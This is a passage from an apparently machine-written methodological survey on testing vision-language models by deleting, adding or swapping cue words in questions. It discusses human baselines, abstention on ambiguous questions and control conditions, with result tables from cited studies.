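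Adding a mark to an image can itself affect a model's output. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2023) found that drawing a red circle directed CLIP's attention to the area inside it. A circle around a person also made CLIP more likely to label that person a criminal or a missing person, probably because news outlets use red circles to mark such people. Newer models are also sensitive to a mark's design. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 16 styles of marker and found that accuracy on the same images and questions could vary by up to 21%. Changing a marker from red to blue changed the models' ranking. The study compared marks with other marks, so it can't show how much SurgCheck's boxes and arrows lowered accuracy.

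The ranking of the four cues may partly reflect how closely the wording of each question resembles the training text. Shin and colleagues conclude from the large drops with boxes and arrows that models are bad at connecting a marked region with an action. But some of the original questions already mention the operator's or the assistant's hand, so descriptions such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand" resemble the training text, while questions about a red box or arrow do not. In some of the published failures, the rewrite also dropped the reference to the hand, which was a clue to which tool the question was about.

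### Adding details that leave the answer alone

Adding a detail to a question shouldn't lower a model's accuracy if the detail is true of the image and doesn't change the answer. People usually say no more than they need to, but listeners have little trouble with a superfluous adjective. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models handle such additions as well as people do.

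One study added either a visual or a relational modifier to 1,000 questions from VQA v2. For example, "Is the dog skateboarding?" became "Is the small dog skateboarding?" or "Is the dog skateboarding on the sidewalk?" Three models from 2024 wrote the modifiers, with instructions to keep the answer the same and not hint at it. Crowdworkers then checked whether the original answer still held, and each model answered the questions that all three had modified.

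Half of the questions had yes-or-no or numerical answers. The table shows the percentage by which accuracy on these questions fell, first for visual modifiers and then for relational ones. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

| Writer of the modifiers | GPT-4o tested | Gemini 1.5 Flash tested | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.06% / 2.91% | 8.71% / 7.08% | 4.86% / 3.78% |
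| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.22% / 8.22% | 11.44% / 13.07% | 8.91% / 6.21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.26% / 3.18% | 5.17% / 6.26% | 1.35% / 3.51% |

The results depend heavily on which model wrote the modifiers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8.22% with Gemini's visual modifiers but barely changed with its own or Claude's. Shah and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. They found no significant change for GPT-4o with its own or Claude's modifiers, or for Claude with its own. Claude's modifiers may have had little effect because they added less detail.

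Relational modifiers weren't consistently harder than visual ones. Averaged over the three writers, scores fell by 3.0% with visual modifiers and 4.8% with relational ones for GPT-4o, by 8.4% and 8.8% for Gemini, and by 5.0% and 4.5% for Claude. For the 500 open-ended questions, GPT-4o rated how similar each answer was to human answers. All the ratings fell, by 1.96% to 8.72%.

These falls may not all reflect errors, because each modifier adds a condition that a model could judge to be false. In an example from the instructions to crowdworkers, "Is there a coffee cup?" became "Is there a white coffee cup?" If the cup were cream-colored, both "yes" and "no" would be defensible. The workers also saw the original answer and only had to say whether it still applied, which probably made them more willing to accept it than if they had answered the new question themselves. Gemini's modifiers might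 have caused the largest falls because they were more detailed, or because they were less accurate.

Adding words can also disturb a model regardless of what the words mean. Mudrakarta and colleagues found that even the prefix "tell me" lowered the accuracy of a 2017 model. A useful control for added modifiers would be a phrase of the same length that describes nothing in the image.

### Cues for sarcasm and response bias

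*PragMatch* combines removing and adding words in a different task, in which a model decides whether a caption is sarcastic about an image. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 images has three captions: a sarcastic one from social media, a literal description, and one from a different but similar-looking image. The correct answer is Yes for the sarcastic caption and No for the other two. The mismatched captions test whether a model recognizes sarcasm or labels any caption that doesn't fit the image as sarcastic.

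On the paired score, a model must be right about both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption for the same image. A model that ignores the input and says Yes with probability *q* gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This is at most 25%, when *q* is one half and the model is guessing Yes or No with equal probability.

A paired score below 25% can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one answer. When InternVL2.5-8B answered directly, it judged 98.0% of the mismatched captions correctly but only 7.7% of the sarcastic ones, because it nearly always said No. Its overall accuracy was 52.9%, and its paired score was 7.4%, almost exactly the product of its accuracies on the two types of caption. People scored 71.5% on the paired measure.

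A strong preference for one answer can also hide what a model can distinguish. Qwen2.5-VL-7B seldom said Yes, and its paired score with direct answers was only 13.4%. But when the researchers compared the probabilities behind its answers, a sarcastic caption ranked above a mismatched one 90.0% of the time.

The researchers then removed three kinds of cue from sarcastic captions and added them to mismatched ones. Lexical cues are words such as "lol" and "ironic", and style cues include hashtags, user mentions and capital letters. In-image text cues are sentences such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'" The researchers didn't alter the image, so the added in-image text was only a sentence at the end of the caption. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three kinds of cue, both for direct answers and for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

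| Model | Prompt | Sarcastic, original | Sarcastic, cues removed | Mismatched, original | Mismatched, cues added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Direct | 7.7% | 5.4% | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Reasoning | 65.4% | 50.1% | 39.9% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 13.9% | 13.6% | 99.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reasoning | 70.8% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Direct | 62.5% | 97.3% | 85.9% | 33.5% |
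| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Reasoning | 96.7% | 93.4% | 29.9% | 1.4% |
| Idefics2-8B | Direct | 10.4% | 6.2% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Idefics2-8B | Reasoning | 56.9% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 48.5% |

(The published table gives a drop of −4.2 for the last pair of figures, but the difference between them is 10.2.)

The in-image text cue had the largest single effect, cutting LLaVA's accuracy on mismatched captions from 85.9% to 9.4% when it answered directly. InternVL and Idefics2 look much more robust in this setting mainly because they answer No to nearly everything, and No is the correct answer for a mismatched caption.

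When LLaVA answered directly, its accuracy on sarcastic captions also rose after the researchers removed the cues, by 34.8 points. If LLaVA had been using those cues to recognize sarcasm, its accuracy should have fallen. The correct answer for every sarcastic caption is Yes, so accuracy on these captions is the share of Yes answers. Adding cues to mismatched captions also made LLaVA say Yes more often, which lowered its accuracy there. Removing and adding cues should have opposite effects on a model that uses them as evidence, so a change in LLaVA's general tendency to say Yes would explain these results better than the meaning of the cues.

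LLaVA's rise may be partly an artifact, though. The original figure covers all 1,000 sarcastic captions, but the researchers could remove cues only from captions that had them. There were 638 with style cues, 505 with in-image text cues and 19 with lexical cues, yet the 19 count for a third of the average. LLaVA may have been better at these captions even before the edit. Qwen's result with reasoning is less open to this objection, because the researchers added cues to all 1,000 mismatched captions. Its accuracy on them rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, so cues meant to suggest sarcasm made it answer No more often.

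Adding a cue may also change the correct answer. A person who sees "lol" or "Yeah, right" after a caption could reasonably decide that the whole post is sarcastic. The task also doesn't depend on the image as much as it should. A text classifier that saw only the captions got 99.6% of the items right, and three of the four models had higher paired scores without the image. LLaVA's rose from 50.6% to 71.6%.

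### Contrary words

When a word is replaced with a contrary one, a model that understands the question has to change its answer. In the photograph of the cups, replacing "left" with "right" changes the correct answer from green to red. A model that ignores the word and answers "green" both times gets half of the individual questions right, but never both questions in a pair. Both questions are equally long and grammatical, and neither has a gap for the model to fill, so the usual objections to deletion don't apply. Akula and colleagues used this method to reword phrases so that they described a different object, and others have swapped "left" and "right" in navigation directions.

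Replacing a word with a contrary one only works when the new question also has a definite answer. For example, a question about the color of the cup under the laptop has no answer if there is no cup there. Researchers also have to determine the new answer, which requires either detailed image annotations or more human work. The new word can also make the question less plausible, so a model might answer wrongly because it expects ordinary scenes.

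Researchers can also keep the sentence and change the image. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) did this for 421 verbs. For example, a sentence about a girl lying on grass might be paired with one picture that matches it and another of a girl sitting on grass. Other pictures changed the subject (a puppy lying on grass) or the object (a girl lying on a beach). The model had to classify each pair as matching or not.

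| Picture | Accuracy of the main model |
|---|---|
| Matches the sentence | 93.8% |
| Shows a different object | 52.4% |
| Shows a different subject | 39.5% |
| Shows a different verb | 27.8% |

The model predicted "match" far too often, so a test with only matching pictures would have made it look excellent. Its average accuracy on matching and non-matching pictures, weighted equally, was 64.3%, not far above the 50% it would get by always predicting "match". The researchers attributed this to noisy training data, since captions from the web often describe their images only loosely. A version trained on a smaller set of captions written by annotators correctly classified 75.2% of the matching pictures and 60.9% of the non-matching ones.

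Verbs were the hardest part of the sentence for all seven versions of the model. By a standard measure of word similarity, the replacement verbs were about as close to the originals as the replacement objects were, and less close than the replacement subjects, so similarity in meaning probably doesn't explain the difficulty. These were early models, and their scores don't describe current ones, but a test that scores only one side of each pair would still reward the same bias.

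### How an encoder can lose a relation

If a model gives the same answer to both sides of a contrary pair, it may have failed to encode the changed word, or it may have encoded the word and lost the information later. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, looked for the changed word inside several models, mainly CLIP. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image using only its text encoder's output for the final token, which serves as a summary of the whole caption.

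Garg and Shani generated captions from Visual Genome's scene graphs, usually five short sentences per caption. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the encoder's numbers and names one of 16 relations. The probe learned only from the original captions. In the test, they changed one relation, so that "A tree is behind a tan cow" became "A tree is in front of a tan cow", and checked whether the probe named the new relation:

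score = share of edited captions for which the probe names the new relation − 1/16

Subtracting 1/16 sets chance to 0, so the highest possible score is about 0.938. For the 12 colors, they subtracted 1/12, which makes the maximum about 0.917. For comparison, they trained a probe on a count of the words in each caption, without their order.

| What the probe reads | Relations | Colors |
|---|---|---|
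| The edited word's own tokens | 0.930 | 0.917 |
| CLIP's summary at the final token | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| An average over all tokens | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| Word counts | 0.372 | 0.332 |

The probe identifies the relation almost perfectly from the relation's own tokens, but this shows only that the encoder keeps track of which word is there, not that it represents how the tree and the cow are arranged. The summary loses most of the information about the relation, and the probe does much worse with it than with simple word counts. The summary keeps almost all the information about color. Even in the least favorable of the five test splits for color, the probe gave the same answer before and after the edit for 86% of the changed relations but only 51% of the changed colors.

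Some of this loss comes from compressing five sentences into one summary. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the score for relations rose to 0.487, but word counts scored 0.938. For colors, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.765 and 0.784. CLIP also kept little information about which object was where. When the researchers swapped the objects, changing "cat on mat" to "mat on cat", for example, a probe distinguished the original caption from the swapped one only 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

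The weakness also appears when CLIP compares captions with images. CLIP scored the original caption as a better fit for the image than the edited one in 61.6% of cases when the edit changed a color, but in only 34.0% when it changed a spatial relation, so it usually preferred the wrong caption after a spatial edit. Yet on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of contrary captions, the same CLIP model chose the correct caption in 69.3% of the pairs with a changed relation. A model can therefore do better than chance on contrary pairs even if its summary preserves little about the relation.

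This gives another possible reason for a small accuracy drop in cue masking. If "behind" hardly affects the summary that CLIP compares with the image, deleting the word won't change much, even though the encoder had represented it.

The explanation may not carry over to chat models, which don't have to compress a question into one summary. While generating an answer, they can draw on the numbers for any earlier token, including "behind". Garg and Shani found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, with a score of at least 0.86 at the relation's own tokens and 0.115 at the last token of the prompt. But they gave LLaVA a caption with a blank gray image and no question, so nothing in the prompt particularly required the last token to encode the relation. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) linked errors on GQA's multi-step relation questions in a small chat model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to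 late layers, where the model draws on the parts of the image that show the relevant objects.

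## Whether the masked question can still be answered

Deleting a relation can also barely change the accuracy of a model that reads every relation correctly, because many questions can be answered without the relation. We therefore can't interpret an accuracy drop without knowing what the deleted words contributed, and researchers who haven't measured this have interpreted drops in opposite ways.

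Liang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *LRTA*, treat a large drop in accuracy as good. Their system, also called LRTA, answers GQA questions by turning the image into a scene graph and the question into a series of steps. When they masked verbs and prepositions at test time, accuracy fell by 26.2 points for LRTA and 19.4 for LXMERT. When they masked attributes, it fell by 21.0 points for LRTA and 9.4 for LXMERT. They caption their results "The larger drop the better" and conclude that LRTA comes closer to understanding the question. Subramanian and colleagues reasoned the same way when they took LXMERT's small drop on NLVR2 as a sign that it made little use of relations.

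Others treat a large drop as bad. Shin and colleagues interpret the accuracy surgical models lose without instrument names as reliance on those names, and *PragMatch* treats losses after cue masking as evidence that models follow surface cues. *Which way is 'right'?* (2023), a study of models that follow navigation instructions, assumes only that a model which attends equally to all types of words should lose equal amounts when each type is masked. It does not judge whether a large drop is good or bad. Even its assumption fails if models need some types of words more often than others.

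Both judgments can be right, because some questions can still be answered without the masked words and others can't. If an image shows two cups, removing the relation that identifies one of them makes the question ambiguous, so accuracy should drop. But a surgeon can see what the instrument in a red box is doing without the word "bipolar", so removing that name shouldn't affect accuracy.

### One question and three photographs

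Deleting "to the left of the laptop" from the question "What color is the cup to the left of the laptop?" leaves "What color is the cup?", which is grammatical but may no longer have a single answer.

| Photograph | Original answer | Answer to "What color is the cup?" |
|---|---|---|
| One green cup, to the left of the laptop | Green | Green |
| Two green cups, one on each side | Green | Green, whichever cup is meant |
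| A green cup on the left, a red cup on the right | Green | Green or red |

Masking the cue doesn't change the answer if every object that fits the remaining words has the same color. This is true of a photograph with one cup, which the noun is enough to identify, and of one with two green cups, where the noun doesn't identify which cup is meant but the answer is green either way. In both photographs, the cue adds no information about the answer once the image and the rest of the question are known, so *I*(*A*; *C* | *R*, *V*) is zero. On a dataset of such photographs, masking would not lower the accuracy of a model that reads relations perfectly or of one that ignores them.

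A masked question can also have a clear answer that differs from the original answer. In the photograph with the red cup, the answer to "Is there a red cup to the left of the laptop?" is no, but the answer to "Is there a red cup?" is yes. Someone who answers the shorter question correctly is marked wrong, because "no" is still scored as the correct answer.

Questions like these also arise without masking. For *IRIS* (2026), ten people wrote questions about the same 50 images, and the questions about 40 of the images were meant to be ambiguous. Two of the ten asked about a mug in a picture that shows two mugs. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) makes clear questions ambiguous by prompting a language model to replace the things they name with vague references. This is nearly the same operation as cue masking, where ambiguity is a side effect rather than the purpose.

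Whether a word is redundant depends largely on what else is in the picture. Dong and colleagues count distractors (objects of the same category as the target). When an image has few distractors, a long phrase usually contains more than a reader needs, and Dong and colleagues found that models can do better on longer phrases for this reason. RefCOCOg averages 1.64 distractors per image. For their own benchmark, Ref-Adv, they chose images with more (4.01 on average) and tried to include only the descriptors needed to identify the target.

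They then had a language model delete one random descriptor from each phrase and rewrite the rest smoothly.

| Model | RefCOCOg, complete | RefCOCOg, one descriptor deleted | Ref-Adv, complete | Ref-Adv, one descriptor deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.9% | 85.3% | 58.3% | 51.9% |
| InternVL-3-14B | 88.5% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 45.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts, but its accuracy drops are only about two points larger. If every descriptor in Ref-Adv were necessary, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a model choosing between them at random would keep at most half of its correct answers. Qwen kept 89% of its accuracy, so either many of the descriptors were redundant or Qwen had been finding the targets without using them.

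The small drops on RefCOCOg show that the models could have used a shortcut, but not that they did. If a person is asked for "the red mug with the chipped handle" and sees only one red mug, they have no reason to check the handle.

### Human accuracy on masked questions

Giving people the masked questions can directly show what the missing words contributed. Let *H* be the accuracy of careful people who know the subject when they answer the masked questions with the same images, scored against the original answers. *H* is high if it is close to people's accuracy on the complete questions, and low if it is well below that. Measuring *H* for questions about surgery would therefore require surgeons.

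Combining *H* with the model's accuracy drop gives four cases:

| | *H* is high | *H* is low |
|---|---|---|
| Small drop | People didn't need the words either. The result can't show whether the model uses them. | The model answers questions that people can't. It probably relies on a shortcut or on successful guesses. |
| Large drop | The model needed words that people can do without. It relied on a revealing word, or the altered wording confused it. | The model lost what a careful reader loses. This is consistent with using the words properly, but breaking a shortcut could look the same. |

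The hypothetical model in the earlier example of accuracy drops got 70 of 100 questions right, and 67 without the relations. Suppose people get 95 of the complete questions right. If they get 93 without the relations, the model's three-point drop is almost no evidence about whether it reads relations. If they get 60, the model is beating them on questions that have lost necessary information, so it must be finding the answers some other way.

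Liang and colleagues' interpretation of LRTA's large drop requires *H* to be low, but they report no human test of the masked questions. Another of their experiments gives a hint about *H*. They trained a version of LRTA on perfect scene graphs, and it answered 93.1% of the validation questions correctly. When they removed all the relations from the graphs, it answered 75.5% correctly, or 81% of its original score. Masking verbs and prepositions in the questions reduced the ordinary LRTA's accuracy to 28.3%, which is 52% of its original score and about the same as a baseline that only gives common answers.

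The two versions differ in training, and a question that still contains "holding" can suggest an answer even if the graph doesn't record who is holding what. But a large share of GQA questions can apparently be answered, or guessed, without knowing how the objects are related. Some of LRTA's drop therefore probably belongs in the cell for a large drop and a high *H*, where a larger drop does not mean a better result.

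In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse of cue masking. They collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities and rewrote each to state what the user had left unsaid. The explicit versions raised accuracy by 8 to 22 points across 45 models. They attribute much of the models' difficulty to the missing information rather than a lack of ability. This would be right if people also struggle with the original questions, but if community members can usually tell from the picture what a user wants, the accuracy gap is a weakness of the models.

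A small drop with a low *H* is the best evidence for shortcuts. Feng and colleagues found an example with input reduction, their method of deleting words for as long as the model's answer stays the same. They used 200 VQA questions that their model answered correctly, giving the complete versions to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. People scored 76.1% on the complete questions and 40.6% on the reduced ones. The model's answers didn't change, but input reduction keeps only deletions that preserve the answer, so the result doesn't carry over to masking a whole cue class.

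#### Guesses and likely answers

A score of 40.6% on fragments of two or three words seems high, and some of it must come from guessing. People shown a yellow flower and the question "flower?" might well answer "yellow", since color is a natural thing to ask about. If *f* is the share of masked questions whose answer is still fixed and *g* is the success rate of guesses on the others, then

*H* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*, so *f* = (*H* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

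For yes-or-no questions, *g* is about one half, so an *H* of 80% would mean that only 60% of the questions still have a fixed answer, assuming people make no mistakes on those. For questions about color, *g* is harder to estimate because people don't guess at random. They guess that bananas are yellow and snow is white, as models do.

A question with a missing noun can still be answered without guessing if the image leaves only one thing the noun could refer to. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example "What toppings are on this?", asked about a picture in which only a hot dog could have toppings. In 48 of a sample of 50 such questions, a majority of annotators chose to answer directly. A researcher who classified masked questions by their text alone would wrongly count these as unanswerable.

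It therefore helps to ask people for their best answer and whether they know it or are guessing. Their best answers give *H*, which is the fairer comparison for a model that has to answer every question. How often they say they know the answer gives an estimate of how many questions remain answerable. *H* isn't a strict upper limit for a model, though, because a model trained on the dataset may have learned which answers are common in it better than people have.

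*H* is also an average, so a score of 60% could mean that 60 of 100 questions are perfectly clear and 40 are unanswerable, or that all of them are somewhat doubtful. Sorting the questions one by one avoids this problem.

### RefCOCOg sorted by human answers

Akula and colleagues shuffled words instead of removing them, and sorted the RefCOCOg test set by whether people could still identify the object described. A phrase went into Ref-Easy if at least three of their five crowdworkers chose the right box for the shuffled version, and into Ref-Hard otherwise. Ref-Easy has 8,034 phrases, such as "The larger of two giraffes", and Ref-Hard has 1,568, such as "A chair with a purse hanging from it".

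Ref-Easy makes up 83.7% of the test set, but this isn't the accuracy of an individual person. If each worker had a 70% chance of choosing the right box for every phrase, at least three out of five would be right

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 83.7%

of the time. The published split is compatible with an individual accuracy anywhere from about 50%, if exactly three workers were right on every easy phrase and none on the hard ones, to about 90%, if all five were right on the easy phrases and two on the hard ones. Setting the 83.7% beside a model's accuracy is therefore only a rough comparison.

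Some phrases probably ended up in the wrong set. The images have 8.2 boxes on average, so three of five workers would seldom pick the right one by guessing among all of them. But if a shuffled phrase leaves two plausible objects and each worker picks one at random, a majority will be right half the time. Ref-Easy must therefore contain some phrases that workers guessed correctly, and Ref-Hard must contain some that careless workers got wrong.

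The researchers trained four models on ordinary phrases and tested them on the complete, unshuffled phrases in each set:

| Tested on | All phrases | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8% | 67.1% | 54.5% |
| CMN | 69.4% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| MattNet | 78.5% | 81.0% | 65.9% |
| ViLBERT | 83.6% | 85.9% | 72.0% |
| People, sample of 100 per set | Not tested | 98% | 95% |

(For people, a phrase counted as correct if at least two of three chose the right box.)

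Three of the models did 13 to 15 points worse on Ref-Hard, while people did only 3 points worse. Akula and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of linguistic structure. The gap is consistent with this, but the sets also differ in other ways. Phrases in Ref-Hard are longer (10.2 words compared with 8.0), and they describe people less often and furniture more often. Either difference could make a phrase harder even for a model that understands word order.

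Shuffling the words in each phrase at test time is a more direct check. CMN fell from 69.4% to 66.4%, MattNet from 78.5% to 75.3%, GroundNet from 65.8% to 57.6% and ViLBERT from 83.6% to 71.4%. Akula and colleagues count ViLBERT's larger drop in its favor and read the other drops as a sign that the models ignore spatial relations. On this test set, that inference is reasonable for CMN and MattNet. For 16.3% of the shuffled phrases, most people failed, so a model that lost only about three points had probably not been using word order for many of those.

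They also tested ViLBERT on 1,500 phrases from each set with the words shuffled, and in a second test they deleted everything except the nouns and adjectives.

| ViLBERT | Complete | Shuffled | Nouns and adjectives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Easy | 86.4% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Ref-Hard | 72.7% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

These figures put ViLBERT in two of the four cases. It lost 21.6 points on Ref-Hard, where people also fail without word order, and a model that uses word order properly should lose accuracy there. But it also lost 11.3 points on Ref-Easy, where most people still found the target. That part of the drop must come from something other than missing information, perhaps unfamiliarity with scrambled text. The overall drop of 12.2 points does not show this distinction, because most of it comes from Ref-Easy, which is a much larger set.

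ViLBERT still found the target for 51.1% of the shuffled phrases in Ref-Hard. The workers' accuracy on this set was at most 40%, because it contains only phrases for which no more than two of the five workers found the target. ViLBERT may have relied on regularities such as which objects people tend to describe. However, the selection exaggerates the difference. Some phrases are in Ref-Hard because the five workers were unlucky, and five new workers would probably do better.

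The sorting also applies only to shuffling. A phrase that people can understand when its words are shuffled may be ambiguous without its prepositions, so the last column of the table has no matching human result. A team that masks relations, attributes and nouns needs a separate *H* for each type of masking.

### When the model may decline to answer

Outside an experiment, people often ask what an ambiguous question means. For *RAcQUEt*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) wrote 500 questions such as "What color is the bus?" for photographs with several buses, and avoided scenes in which one object stood out. In 91% of a sample of 100 human replies, the person either asked which object was meant or described more than one. GPT-4o, the best model tested, described more than one object 43.3% of the time and never asked which was meant.

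When the models chose one object without comment, they chose the largest object or the one closest to the center of the picture 76–78% of the time, compared with 45–52% for a random choice. People also tend to ask about large, central objects, so when the phrase "to the left of the laptop" is masked, a model can often answer correctly by describing the most prominent cup.

Suppose that a model gets 100 complete questions right. After masking, 60 still have a fixed answer and 40 could refer to either of two objects. The accuracy drop depends on what the model does with those 40:

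| Response to the ambiguous questions | Correct answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 80 | 20 points |
| Chooses the larger object, which is the right one in 32 cases | 92 | 8 points |
| Declines to answer | 60 | 40 points |

Ordinary accuracy counts declining to answer as an error, so the model that declines has the largest drop, even though it may be the only one that detected that words were missing.

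Most models don't decline to answer unless the prompt mentions that option. On Jang and Kim's most ambiguous questions, such as "What shape is this furniture?" about a room full of furniture, GPT-5 asked for clarification 0.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 0.9%. When the prompt described the possible responses, including asking for clarification, GPT-5's rate rose only to 4.8%, but Qwen's to 46.1%.

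Whether a model declines a question also depends on why the question can't be answered. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), annotators turned clear questions about the inside of buildings into unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 86.3% of the questions that asked for information missing from the video, such as the area of a bedroom. It declined only 4.4% of those that could refer to several things, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with more than one white cabinet. No model declined more than 10.6% of these ambiguous questions, while people declined 88.6%. Masking a relation or an attribute usually creates this kind of ambiguity, so a low rate of refusal after masking is weak evidence that the questions are still clear.

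A firmer prompt can make the same model decline far more unanswerable questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered college-level questions so that they no longer had a reliable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of these under a standard prompt and 41.7% under a prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer. Its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5's rate of declining rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%.

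Letting a model refuse can also lead it to give fewer correct answers when the evidence is partial. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided questions about videos into answerable, guessable and unanswerable, where guessable means that visible clues narrow the answer. They first asked for a brief answer, then used a prompt that allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal.

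| Model | Answerable, correct (brief / choice) | Unanswerable, refused (brief / choice) | Guessable, refused (choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97.7% / 92.4% | 47.9% / 78.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.7% / 95.7% | 39.4% / 86.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.6% / 89.3% | 10.6% / 86.8% | 51.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.3% / 81.2% | 3.2% / 87.8% | 59.7% |

VideoLLaMA3 gave an answer supported by the clues to 76.1% of the guessable questions with the brief prompt, but to only 32.0% with the choice of responses. Many masked questions are guessable, so the same model could show a small drop in a test that requires an answer and a much larger one in a test that allows refusals.

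The wording of a "cannot tell" option also affects how often models choose it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests small models on foggy images. When visibility was 7.8 meters, Qwen-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but "I don't know" for only 53%. Smol-2.2B chose the longer option for 96% of the questions about clear images. Researchers who add a "cannot tell" option should therefore offer it on the original questions too, where a careful model should rarely need it.

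Scoring the option requires deciding what counts as declining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, accepts either a request for clarification or a reply that covers the different interpretations. Accepting both seems sensible, since people don't agree on which is better. When Jang and Kim asked annotators how they would respond to 50 of the most ambiguous questions, the majority chose to ask for clarification on only 32.

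A model's refusals can't replace the human test. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on questions about scenes where something blocks the view. No model both refused more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was correct in more than 55% of its refusals. Some models may still detect an ambiguity that doesn't show in their answers. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, and it distinguished ambiguous from clear questions with 77.2% accuracy on one dataset and 93.8% on another. On the first dataset, Qwen almost never asked for clarification unprompted. The classifier may have used telltale wording, such as "this" without a noun, so its accuracy doesn't prove that Qwen had compared the question with the image.

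Researchers can give credit for correct refusals by scoring questions in pairs. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question correctly and declines its unsolvable counterpart. For cue masking, each pair would be the original question and a masked version that people can't answer. A model that never refuses would score zero, and so would one that always refuses. If people can still answer the masked question, the model should get credit only for answering both versions correctly.

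## Separating the missing cue from unfamiliar wording and guessing

A model may lose accuracy on masked questions because it needed the missing words. It may also misread the masked questions because they are so unlike its training text. Or it may have been guessing from part of the input, and masking a word made its guesses less accurate. Checking whether people can still answer the questions doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also need controls that change the wording without removing the cue, and others that withhold the image or the question.

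### Deleting other words instead

Matched random deletion disrupts a question's wording about as much as cue masking does but leaves the cue in place. For each question, researchers delete the same number of words as in the main test, at about the same position, but choose them at random from outside the cue class. If this lowers accuracy as much as deleting relation words does, the drop from deleting relation words isn't evidence that the model depends on them more than on other words.

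The first words of a question usually show what kind of answer it needs, so removing them can do more harm than removing later ones. Removing four words in a row also damages a sentence differently from removing four scattered ones. Because a single random deletion may hit an important word, researchers should repeat the test with several random deletions and average the results.

Take the earlier photograph with small cups on both sides of a laptop. These are some controls for deleting "to the left of":

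| Version | Question | Cue | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What color is the small cup to the left of the laptop? | Present | Intact |
| Relation deleted | What color is the small cup the laptop? | Missing | Broken |
| Four other words deleted | What color to the left of the laptop? | Present | Broken |
| Relation deleted, grammar repaired | What color is the small cup near the laptop? | Missing | Intact |
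| Reworded | The small cup to the left of the laptop is what color? | Present | Intact |

The third row shows the main weakness of random deletion. The deletion there keeps the relation but removes "small cup", so the question no longer names its object. A large drop after random deletion can come from lost information as well as broken grammar, so it doesn't measure the effect of bad grammar alone. Random deletion is still useful for comparing the cue with an average word.

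A closer comparison deletes the same words but changes the photograph. If the photograph shows only one cup, "What color is the small cup the laptop?" is just as ungrammatical, but the model doesn't need the missing relation to answer it. Suppose that deleting relations lowers a model's accuracy by 4 percentage points on photographs like this and by 16 on photographs where the relation identifies the cup. The broken wording would then account for about 4 of the 16 points and the missing information for about 12. This assumes that the broken wording lowers accuracy equally in both cases, which may be wrong if the photographs with several cups are harder to begin with. GQA's scene graphs would make it fairly easy to sort the photographs into these two groups.

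Repairing the grammar of a masked question also tests whether broken grammar explains the low accuracy. If accuracy is still low when the question refers to "the small cup near the laptop", broken grammar can't be the cause. But new wording can lower accuracy even when it keeps every cue, as it did in the surgical tests by Drago and colleagues. A repaired question therefore needs its own control, a question reworded about as much with the cue still in it.

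### Training on incomplete inputs

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to make them familiar through training. The argument for this comes from research on feature importance, which tries to find the parts of an input that matter most to a model's prediction. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier that correctly labeled 76.68% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with an average color, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new copy trained on pictures altered this way scored 63.53%.

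Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures. Unfamiliarity probably explains a smaller share of the drop for questions, because missing words resemble their neighbors less often than missing pixels do. Still, retraining also recovered most of what LXMERT lost on GQA.

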